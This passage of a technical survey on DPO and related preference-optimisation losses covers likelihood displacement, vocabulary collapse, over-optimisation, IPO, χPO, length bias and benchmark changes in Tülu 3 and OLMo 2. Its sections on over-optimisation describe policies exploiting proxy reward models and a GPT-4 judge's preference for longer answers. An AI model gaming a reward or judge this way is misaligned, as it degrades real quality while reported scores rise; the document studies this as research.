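*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the chosen response's falling probability to the term $Z(x)$ cancelling from the DPO loss, which leaves the loss with no information about responses outside the pair. This is why, in the earlier example about Australia's capital, a policy that mostly answered "Melbourne" had the same loss as one that mostly answered "Canberra".

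Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty on changes in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2.$$

The bars mean that each probability is averaged per token, so that long responses don't distort the sum. Ignoring this averaging, the penalty in the example is zero for the policy that mostly answers "Canberra" and $5.3\lambda$ for the one that mostly answers "Melbourne". On UltraFeedback, training with the penalty kept the chosen responses about as likely as before. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and 9% on general benchmarks. N-DPO also changes the DPO term itself to use per-token averages, so the penalty may not account for all of these gains.

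*Suan* uses a similar idea but pulls each response back towards its reference probability separately and limits how strong the pull can be. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that with this method the chosen responses kept their probability and the models refused fewer harmless requests than after DPO.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. Let $t$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. KL divergence averages $f(t) = t \log t$ over responses drawn from the reference model. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at $t = 1$. The ratios must average 1 over all possible responses, so they can't all fall to 0.37. But Pipano and colleagues prove that a penalty covering only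 the responses in the dataset gives exactly the same DPO loss. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy gives both the chosen and the rejected response at most 37% of their reference probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

The SquaredPO loss therefore uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, chosen from functions whose lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above. Its implicit reward is $\beta (\log t)/t$ instead of $\beta \log t$. If a response's probability falls to half its reference value, its effective $\beta$ doubles, which discourages a further fall.

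Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the model's original summaries.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

With DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. This is clear evidence that SquaredPO causes less displacement, but not that it produces a better model, since it never did much better than the model it started from. Both losses also used the same $\beta$ of 0.01. At that value, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 7.4 once the log probability of the rejected response has fallen by 5, while DPO needs a change of about 740. SquaredPO's lower figure may therefore be partly due to its updates fading much earlier,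 and DPO with a larger $\beta$ would have been a fairer comparison.

### Vocabulary collapse

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme failure. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations by how serious the consequences would be. The model put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when it generated text, it wrote almost nothing except the meaningless token "textt". Of 17 base models trained this way, 14 collapsed, most of them onto a single token.

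The chosen response can become less likely because training shifts the model's final hidden vectors by roughly the same vector $b$ at every position, for every prompt, and in both chosen and rejected responses. The shift lowers the scores of both responses by similar amounts, so the gap between them, and therefore the ranking loss, hardly changes. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered each response's log probability per token by between 15 and 65 but changed the gap by less than 3 on average. It also adds $u_z \cdot b$ to the logit of every token $z$. Once this raises some token's logit above that of the model's normal first choice, the model favours that token instead.

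Li and colleagues tested this by adding the vector $b$ to an untrained copy of the model. This produced the collapse, whereas adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of $b$'s effect from the logits of the collapsed model cut the share of degenerate responses from 100% to zero. The collapse isn't the squeezing effect, because the winning tokens had extremely low probability under the base model.

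Ordinary DPO did not collapse. Li and colleagues attribute this to how large the gap must be before each loss's gradient fades. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's gradient is almost zero once the total gap has changed by 50, or about 0.3 per token for a response of 182 tokens. Their ranking loss averages log probabilities over tokens and keeps widening the gap until it reaches about 42 per token.

| Loss, trained on UltraFeedback pairs | Starting model | Gap per token at which the push fades | Degenerate responses | Win rate against starting model |
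|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, with a reference model | Llama-2-7B base | 42 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | Llama-2-7B base | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | Llama-2-7B base | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

All four rows come from the longest training runs, which were three times the normal length. The first row shows that a reference model alone gives no protection. In the third row, the responses had become worse without being repetitive. The same recipe had a win rate of 63% after training of normal length.

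Remedies that act on response probabilities did not remove the problem. On Llama-2 with the driving data, an SFT-type term, N-DPO and DPO-Positive each left 71% to 81% of the displaced probability on a single token. With the SFT-type term, however, only 2% of responses were degenerate, so the problem rarely appeared in the text. Penalising $b$ directly while also hiding it from part of the loss prevented the collapse in all four models tested, with little effect on ranking accuracy.

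### When a fall is harmless

Li and colleagues describe displacement, a fall in the chosen response's probability during training, as routine and not pathological in itself. Razin and colleagues concede that DPO's success in general use suggests displacement is often harmless.

In some cases, the theory predicts that the chosen response should become less likely. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, $\beta$ is 1, and their rewards are 3, 1 and 0. The best policy gives them probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If the dataset contains only the pair with rewards 1 and 0, the chosen response ought to fall from 33% to 11%, because a better response exists. This must be common in delta learning, where the chosen responses are often mediocre. But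 nothing in the pair identifies the better response, and the loss would be just as low if the probability had gone to a terrible one.

Im and colleagues give another reason why output can improve even when the chosen response becomes less likely. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens in a response changed by less than 2.5 in log probability during DPO, but the token that fell furthest typically fell by about 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens account for much of the total fall. If the model stops using one phrase and says the same thing in other words, the original response therefore becomes far less likely.

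That explanation doesn't fit every run. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability even faster than the chosen response did, though they should have gained if probability were moving to other wordings. The rephrasings tested are a tiny sample of possible wordings, but the rising probability of the top token suggests squeezing.

To tell the cases apart, developers need to check which outputs gain probability. Where responses fall into clear types, as with refusals, the simplest test is to sample from the model during training and count each type. For open-ended text, Li and colleagues measure how much of the displaced probability goes to a single token and how much goes to tokens far down the model's ranking. They also track which tokens the shared shift $b$ favours. In seven of nine models, the token that eventually took over was among the eight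 tokens that $b$ favoured most well beforehand, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs does not provide this warning. Across 17 of their runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked pairs more accurately tended to write responses that independent reward models scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

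## Over-optimisation against a fixed set of pairs

As DPO training continues, the model fits its preference pairs more closely, but after some point its responses get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Researchers first measured it in RLHF, where the usual explanation is that the policy learns to produce responses the reward model scores too highly. DPO has no separate reward model and scores no new responses during training, so it is less clear what the policy could be exploiting.

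### Over-optimisation in RLHF

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation against learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the policy's proxy score kept rising, but its score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose and then fell.

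Larger proxies and more pairs led to better true scores. Using four times as many pairs helped substantially, but training the proxy on the same pairs four times instead of once made no difference.

The KL penalty made the policy settle sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early.

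### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for this pattern in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 pairs of summaries for one pass through the data. They did 63 runs, covering three losses, three model sizes and seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, at four points during training and at the end.

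For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The runs with a small $\beta$, which let the policy move furthest, typically did best after a quarter of the epoch, and their win rates then declined while the KL divergence kept rising. The remaining three quarters of the pairs were new to the model, but training on them still made its summaries worse, so over-optimisation doesn't require repeated passes over the same data.

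The 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did at the same settings, and it began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues also found over-optimisation when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and SLiC, so the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to summarisation.

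With only 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the exact peak of any single run is uncertain. The rise and fall is much better established because it appears across dozens of runs.

To describe the curve, they borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

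Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b \log d$. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

If $a$ were 25 and $b$ were 10, for example, the win rate would peak at 44.8% at a KL divergence of about 20. It would be 37.9% at a divergence of 5 and 27.6% at 80.

This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the results give no particular reason to prefer the logarithm. The formula also fails near the start of training, where it gives a win rate of zero even though an untrained policy wins some comparisons. And since $a$ and $b$ come from finished runs, a developer can't use the formula to predict where the peak will be on a new dataset.

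### Length is only part of the problem

DPO often makes answers longer, so the models might have been exploiting a preference for length. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by adding a length penalty to the training of the 2.8B model. Compared with the model trained without the penalty, it still over-optimised, possibly more, and did worse at low KL divergence.

They then measured how closely the implicit reward followed length, using the models' own summaries of held-out posts and the regression

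$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the summary and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length doesn't explain. Length explained far more of the variation for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when a tighter KL budget kept the policy close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies more on simple features such as length. That would help explain why small models are so fragile, though the regression shows only a correlation.

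### Why the loss doesn't show when to stop

Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline. Developers usually look for the best stopping point using the loss on held-out pairs or reward accuracy, but neither was much use here. Reward accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO there was a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted the win rate no better than reward accuracy did.

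A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore keep one from well after performance peaked. The log probability of the chosen responses isn't a reliable stopping signal either, because win rates at first rose as these responses became less likely, and fell only later. It is safer to save checkpoints often, starting within the first quarter of the epoch, and have a judge compare responses sampled from each. This takes more work than reading a loss curve, and the selected checkpoint will reflect any bias in the judge.

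### What the pairs leave undetermined

In DPO, the implicit reward is calculated from the policy's own probabilities. If the reward rises for a response that nobody compared, the model has also become more likely to write that response. Errors in the reward for unfamiliar responses therefore change the policy directly, without a separate step that searches for flaws in a reward model.

The pairs do little to prevent such errors. If a prompt has $N$ possible responses, their probabilities have $N - 1$ degrees of freedom, because they must add up to 1. One preference pair constrains only the ratio between two of these probabilities. Even a very large dataset covers a tiny part of all possible prompts and responses.

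The smallest case has three responses. In an example from Im and colleagues, the reference model writes A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, and the only pair prefers B to A. Suppose the true quality scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Training could then go like this:

| Stage | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C (never compared) | Loss | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
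| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 10% | 58% | 32% | 0.598 | 1.26 |
| Late | 1% | 29% | 70% | 0.513 | 0.59 |

The loss falls throughout training, while quality rises and then falls. At first, replacing A with B improves quality more than the slight growth of C reduces it. Later, hardly any of A is left to replace, and C takes probability from B as well.

Rafailov and colleagues use a slightly different case, in which the same two responses are labelled twice, with opposite preferences. The loss then reaches a true minimum whenever the ratio between the two responses' probabilities stays at its original value. If they started out equally likely, a policy that writes each of them half the time reaches this minimum, and so can one that nearly always writes a third response. Probability can therefore move to a response outside the pair even when training doesn't stop too early.

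This argument covers what the loss permits, but a network may behave differently in practice. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three branches at each step. They fine-tuned it on three paths, then trained it on a single preference pair using DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three methods, much of the probability moved to paths outside the training data, often to just a few of them. The amounts differed when they repeated the DPO run, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine them.

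Training on a single pair is an extreme case. A language model trains on many thousands of pairs, and because it uses the same weights for every prompt, what it learns from one prompt often improves its responses to others. This is presumably why quality rises at first.

### A finite target for the margin

IPO (identity preference optimisation) addresses a different weakness, which is that the DPO margin can grow without limit when each pair has a single verdict. Raising $\beta$ doesn't prevent this. If 99% of labellers prefer the chosen response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap between the two log probabilities has to change by 46, and a larger $\beta$ reduces that change. If all of them prefer it, the required change is infinite for any $\beta$, so the best DPO policy never writes the rejected response.

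*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports the view of IPO's inventors that classical RLHF has some protection against over-optimisation, because learning a separate reward function is itself a source of regularisation. DPO does not learn a separate reward function, so it lacks this source of regularisation.

IPO replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy. Its best policy is

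$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the exponent has a limit. Suppose there are two responses, the comparison policy picks each half the time, and one always beats the other. Counting a response against itself as a tie, the better one wins 75% of its comparisons on average and the worse one 25%. The difference is 0.5, so the gap in log probability should change by exactly $1/(2\beta)$. This gives the squared loss

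$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the same margin as in DPO, so $m/\beta$ is the change in the gap since the start of training. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the target is 5. (The version $(m-1)^2$ given earlier differs only in the scale of $\beta$.)

IPO uses the same target for every pair, so it can be too small for some of them. Chen and colleagues point out in their study of preference rankings that the target must be large enough to overcome the reference model's bias. If the reference model gives a rejected response a log probability 20 higher than the chosen one's, a perfect IPO fit with a target of 5 still leaves the rejected response 15 higher.

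The evidence for IPO is fairly good. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not. In the Pythia runs, IPO stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$ and lost less quality. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) found IPO to be a strong baseline on an 8B Llama model, although a new method that also uses numerical ratings did better.

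The 1B Pythia model over-optimised with IPO too, so *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) puts it too strongly when it states that IPO resolves over-optimisation because its preferences are bounded while DPO's implicit reward is not. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) identifies a likely reason IPO can still over-optimise: it controls the ratio between the two responses in a pair but not how far the policy moves from the reference model. In the three-response example, the middle policy fits a target of 2 perfectly, but so does a policy that writes C 90% of the time, B 8.5% and A 1.5%.

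### Stopping sooner or raising beta

A developer can also keep plain DPO and limit how far the policy moves, either by training for less time or by raising $\beta$. Neither option needs extra data or compute, but no single training length or value of $\beta$ works in every case.

*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compared methods over several epochs and values of $\beta$, on models ranging from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B, DPO's best win rate against the instruction-tuned baseline was 64.5%, at $\beta = 0.01$. But DPO generally needed careful tuning, and its results were unstable when $\beta$ changed. In the Reddit runs described earlier, DPO's win rate collapsed when Pipano and colleagues used the same $\beta$ on a Llama 3 model of the same size, so a value that works on one dataset can evidently be much too small on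 another.

MMPO, the method the 2025 paper proposes, also declined. On a 1B Llama model, it reached 62% to 67% within two epochs, then settled at 51% to 54% by the fifth.

The most detailed evidence comes from small models, because Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters. Their larger models degraded less, but an 8B model collapsed in the Reddit runs, so size alone does not prevent collapse. How a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would respond to the same training is still unknown.

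### A penalty that notices rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is itself too weak. Let $t$ again be the ratio of a response's policy probability to its reference probability. KL divergence is the average of $\log t$ over the policy's responses, while chi-squared divergence is, up to constants, the average of $t$ over the same responses.

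If training raises a response from 0.1% to 50%, $t$ is 500. The response adds 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1, to the KL divergence but 0.5 × 500 = 250 to the chi-squared average. The larger penalty makes sense because a response the reference model writes once in a thousand samples will appear in very few pairs, so any estimate of its quality is unreliable. Huang and colleagues prove that chi-squared divergence, unlike KL divergence, limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

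Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log t$ in the implicit reward with

$$\phi(t) = t + \log t,$$

and also limits how large the margin can get. The logarithm has to stay because, with a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy could give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the derivation of the loss would fail. The new term matters most for responses that gain probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an increase of 1 in implicit reward multiplies a response's probability by about 22,000 in DPO. In χPO, a response that starts at its reference probability becomes only about nine times more likely.

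An example from Huang and colleagues shows why this helps. Suppose the reference model gives a decent response 50% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. It also gives two rare responses, one excellent and one terrible, 5% of the time each. The true scores are 1 for the excellent response, 0.5 for the decent one and 0 for the other two. In a small dataset the rare responses may never appear, in which case the learner has no data to distinguish them.

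If the guess is wrong and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best DPO policy gives the terrible response 94% of the time. The best χPO policy gives it 26% of the time and the decent response 72%. The average true score is 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO, compared with 0.30 before training. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 brings DPO's score up to 0.33. But Huang and colleagues prove that in a harder version of the problem, no value of $\beta$ lets DPO match χPO.

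χPO also has a general guarantee. The number of pairs it needs to compete with a good policy grows with the average of $t$ under that policy, whatever other policies the model could represent. In the example, this average is 2 for a policy that always gives the decent response and 20 for one that always gives the excellent response, so competing with the second takes about ten times as many pairs. Adding an SFT term to DPO provides no such guarantee for realistic language models. But the proof for χPO assumes that the network can represent the best policy, and nobody knows how to find the ideal $\beta$ from the data alone.

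Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia-1B, and Pipano and colleagues later tested it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two studies used different baselines, so their win rates cannot be compared.

| Model | $\beta$ | Loss | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.05 | DPO | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.05 | χPO | 56.5% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
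| Pythia-1B | 0.005 | DPO | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.005 | χPO | 50.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.01 | DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.01 | χPO | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |

After one epoch at a $\beta$ of 0.05, a standard setting, the difference between DPO and χPO on Pythia is within the noise. On Llama, DPO was slightly ahead after one epoch, and the two were almost level on AlpacaEval 2. χPO mainly protects against a bad choice of $\beta$ or too much training. This protection is limited, since χPO's win rate on Pythia fell to 48.0% after four epochs at the larger $\beta$. χPO also stays much closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, so part of its advantage may come from stronger regularisation. A comparison at equal KL divergence would help settle this.

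### Reward models and ensembles

Another way to stop the margin from growing without limit is to bring back a reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) trains the policy so that its margin on a pair matches the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. If the reward model scores the chosen response only slightly higher, the target margin is small.

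A policy distilled from one reward model won 48.2% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 48.2%. A policy distilled from an ensemble of reward models, which makes training less dependent on any one model's errors, won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. That is a small improvement for training several additional models. The paper also proves that a version of DPO with an added KL penalty has a finite optimum. But the proof covers only a single pair and assumes that training can set each of the two probabilities directly, whereas in a real network both depend on shared weights.

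*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble of policies instead, such as four trained in parallel, each on its own GPU. To answer a prompt, the system proposes a response and either accepts it or tries again. The share of accepted responses fell towards zero as the ensemble trained for more epochs, presumably because the policies came to disagree about responses outside the data. At an acceptance rate of 1%, an answer would take 100 attempts on average. A variant that uses the mean and standard deviation across the ensemble kept the rate at about 80%, which means roughly 1.2 attempts per answer.

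## What DPO changes in direct answers

A DPO run that stops in time usually improves a model, though not in every respect. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights of its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models after each stage of training, so anyone can compare the models just before and just after DPO, and see what later reinforcement learning added.

### Scores before and after DPO

Tülu 3 builds on Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 builds on the institute's own base models. Each cell below lists the scores after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Tülu 3 figures come from *Tülu 3* by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), and the OLMo 2 figures come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

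| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 61.1 → 60.8 → 61.3 |
| PopQA (recall of obscure facts) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 23.6 → 23.5 → 23.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | 48.6 → 56.0 → 56.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 25.3 → 30.3 → 32.5 |
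| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 74.6 → 82.6 → 85.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 66.9 → 73.0 → 72.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged chat) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 10.2 → 27.9 → 29.1 |
| Safety (average of several tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 94.6 → 93.7 → 93.3 |

DPO raised scores most on chat benchmarks graded by a judge. AlpacaEval 2 alone accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement in the overall average for the two smaller models, and more than half for the 70B model. Math scores, which depend on correctness rather than style, also improved a good deal. However, the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 on MATH after DPO. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 67.3.

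DPO did little for recall. Across three sizes of Tülu 3 and four of OLMo 2, it changed PopQA scores by between −2.3 and +1.0 points. Safety scores fell in all seven models, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Refusals also fell in the likelihood displacement experiments, but the preference pairs used here cover many subjects, and the cause may be different.

IFEval rose in all seven, whereas it had fallen in the three models trained on Olmo 3's preference pairs, probably because the Tülu 3 developers built pairs for this skill. They took prompts with explicit constraints, had GPT-4o relax one constraint, and used the response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original. Adding these pairs clearly raised IFEval in their tests. The final 8B mix included them and the 70B mix didn't, which is consistent with the 8B model gaining 8.3 points and the 70B model 0.5, though the 70B model also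 had less room to improve. Pairs built for mathematics and programming didn't raise the scores they were meant to improve.

The gains between checkpoints could simply come from more data, because the DPO stage adds new prompts and other models' responses as well as a new loss. For the Think model in *Olmo 3* (2025), at least, the gains must have come from the contrast with the rejected responses, because further SFT on the chosen responses alone made that model worse.

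### Warmth in place of help

None of these benchmarks tests whether advice is useful to somebody in trouble. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, wrote 230 requests for advice to find out how often models offer comfort instead of an answer. In one illustration, a frightened user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful reply mentions claiming unemployment benefit and checking health insurance. A kind reply that only suggests taking time and leaning on friends fails.

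Two raters score each reply with a deletion test. Each rater mentally removes every purely supportive sentence and judges what remains. The score is 0 or 1 if the remainder is still a complete reply, 2 if it is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing is left. A reply counts as a failure if its average score is at least 2.

The benchmark crosses two features of a request: whether the user is distressed, and whether a hard fact, such as an age limit, rules out the obvious answer. When a distressed user wants only comfort, the scoring reverses and unsolicited problem-solving counts as a failure. The table gives the failure rates for OLMo 2 7B.

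| Type of request | Requests | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard fact and distress | 65 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Hard fact only | 65 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Neither | 65 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Distress only, comfort wanted | 35 | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |

The top row corresponds to 34 failures for the base model, 34 after SFT and 9 after DPO. Although the first two counts are the same, the significance test that Ariel and Laban report implies that SFT fixed about 14 requests and broke about 14 others. The base model's output was often incoherent, so many of its failures were probably of a different kind from those after SFT. The drop after DPO is much too large to be chance.

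Two language models scored the replies in this experiment, and they agreed only moderately. Ariel and Laban therefore scored 25 replies from each checkpoint themselves, drawn from all four types of request. By their average scores, 6 of the base model's replies failed, compared with 8 of the SFT model's and 1 of the DPO model's. They had chosen the sample so that about half of the replies from each checkpoint were ones GPT-4.1 had marked as failures, so the human check supports the direction of the effect but doesn't estimate its size.

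These results come from one model and one training run. Ariel and Laban found similar drops between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, and between two instruction-tuned releases of Mistral 7B, but neither comparison isolates DPO. The effect also depends on the preference pairs. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rated responses on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, which gave grounds for marking down a reply that offered only sympathy. A dataset whose judges rewarded reassurance might well have the opposite effect. The result shows that this DPO stage reduced empty warmth that remained after this SFT stage, not that preference training does so in general.

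The bottom row shows that DPO didn't reduce unsolicited advice to people who wanted comfort. This suggests that it made the model more inclined to give practical content whether or not the user wanted it. DPO also often makes replies longer, which would make the deletion test easier to pass.

### How a small difference in length grows

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this growth with Pythia 2.8B. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Chosen responses were only 5% and 8% longer, yet after DPO the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

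Raheja and Pochhi trace the length bias to the gradient, which favours longer text whenever the chosen responses are systematically longer. This explains why responses get longer, but not by how much. The increase can be large partly because the loss contains no target length, just as it contained no target number of headings in the experiment where a preference for three headings over two produced 81. A small change in the probability of stopping can also double the average length. If a model ended its response with probability 1/80 after each token, its responses would average 80 tokens, and halving that probability would raise the average to 160.

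Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but that length explained between 30% and 46% of the reward's variation on the trained model's own answers. Checking the reward on the training pairs would therefore not have revealed this dependence on length.

Their remedy, R-DPO, adds a term for length to the margin:

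$$m_{\text{R}} = m + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big).$$

The plus sign discourages length because the loss gives less weight to pairs whose margin is already large. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair with a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100 starts with a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.12. If the lengths are swapped, the margin starts at −2 and the weight at 0.88. The model then learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen.

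On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. R-DPO kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the GPT-4 judge's bias towards longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features. This can't fully explain over-optimisation, because a length penalty did not prevent it in the later Pythia experiments on Reddit summaries.

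### Averaging over tokens

Another approach changes the unit of the reward. DPO adds up the change in log probability over all the tokens of a response, so a long response can contribute more to the margin simply because it has more tokens. Length-normalised DPO uses the average instead, dividing each implicit reward $\hat r$ by the number of tokens in the response:

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\hat r(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}.$$

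Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, go further and drop the reference model. They argue that the reward should match what guides generation, where no reference model is present. Their margin compares the policy's own average log probabilities and subtracts a fixed target $\gamma$:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma.$$

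Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The reference model gives them log probabilities of −246 and −92. After some training, the policy gives them −240 and −90. The average log probability per token has therefore risen by 0.02 in both responses, so the chosen response has gained no per-token advantage over the rejected one.

| Loss | Settings | Margin | Loss value | Push per token, chosen | Push per token, rejected |
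|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | $\beta$ = 5 | 5 × (0.02 − 0.02) = 0 | 0.693 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| SimPO | $\beta$ = 2, $\gamma$ = 1 | 2 × (−0.8 + 0.9) − 1 = −0.8 | 1.171 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The last two columns leave out the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for both responses in a pair. The uniform gain raises the margin in DPO but not in length-normalised DPO. SimPO's margin doesn't depend on the starting point. The chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.1 higher than the rejected response's, but the difference must reach $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.5, before the SimPO margin reaches zero. Without the division by length, the chosen response's log-probability would be 150 lower, and training would have to greatly increase the probability of long text to close the gap.

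The table also shows why a typical $\beta$ is about 0.1 for DPO and 5 for the normalised version. Dividing 5 by the response length gives 0.05 for a 100-token response and 0.017 for a 300-token one. Normalisation therefore also loosens the restraint on long responses.

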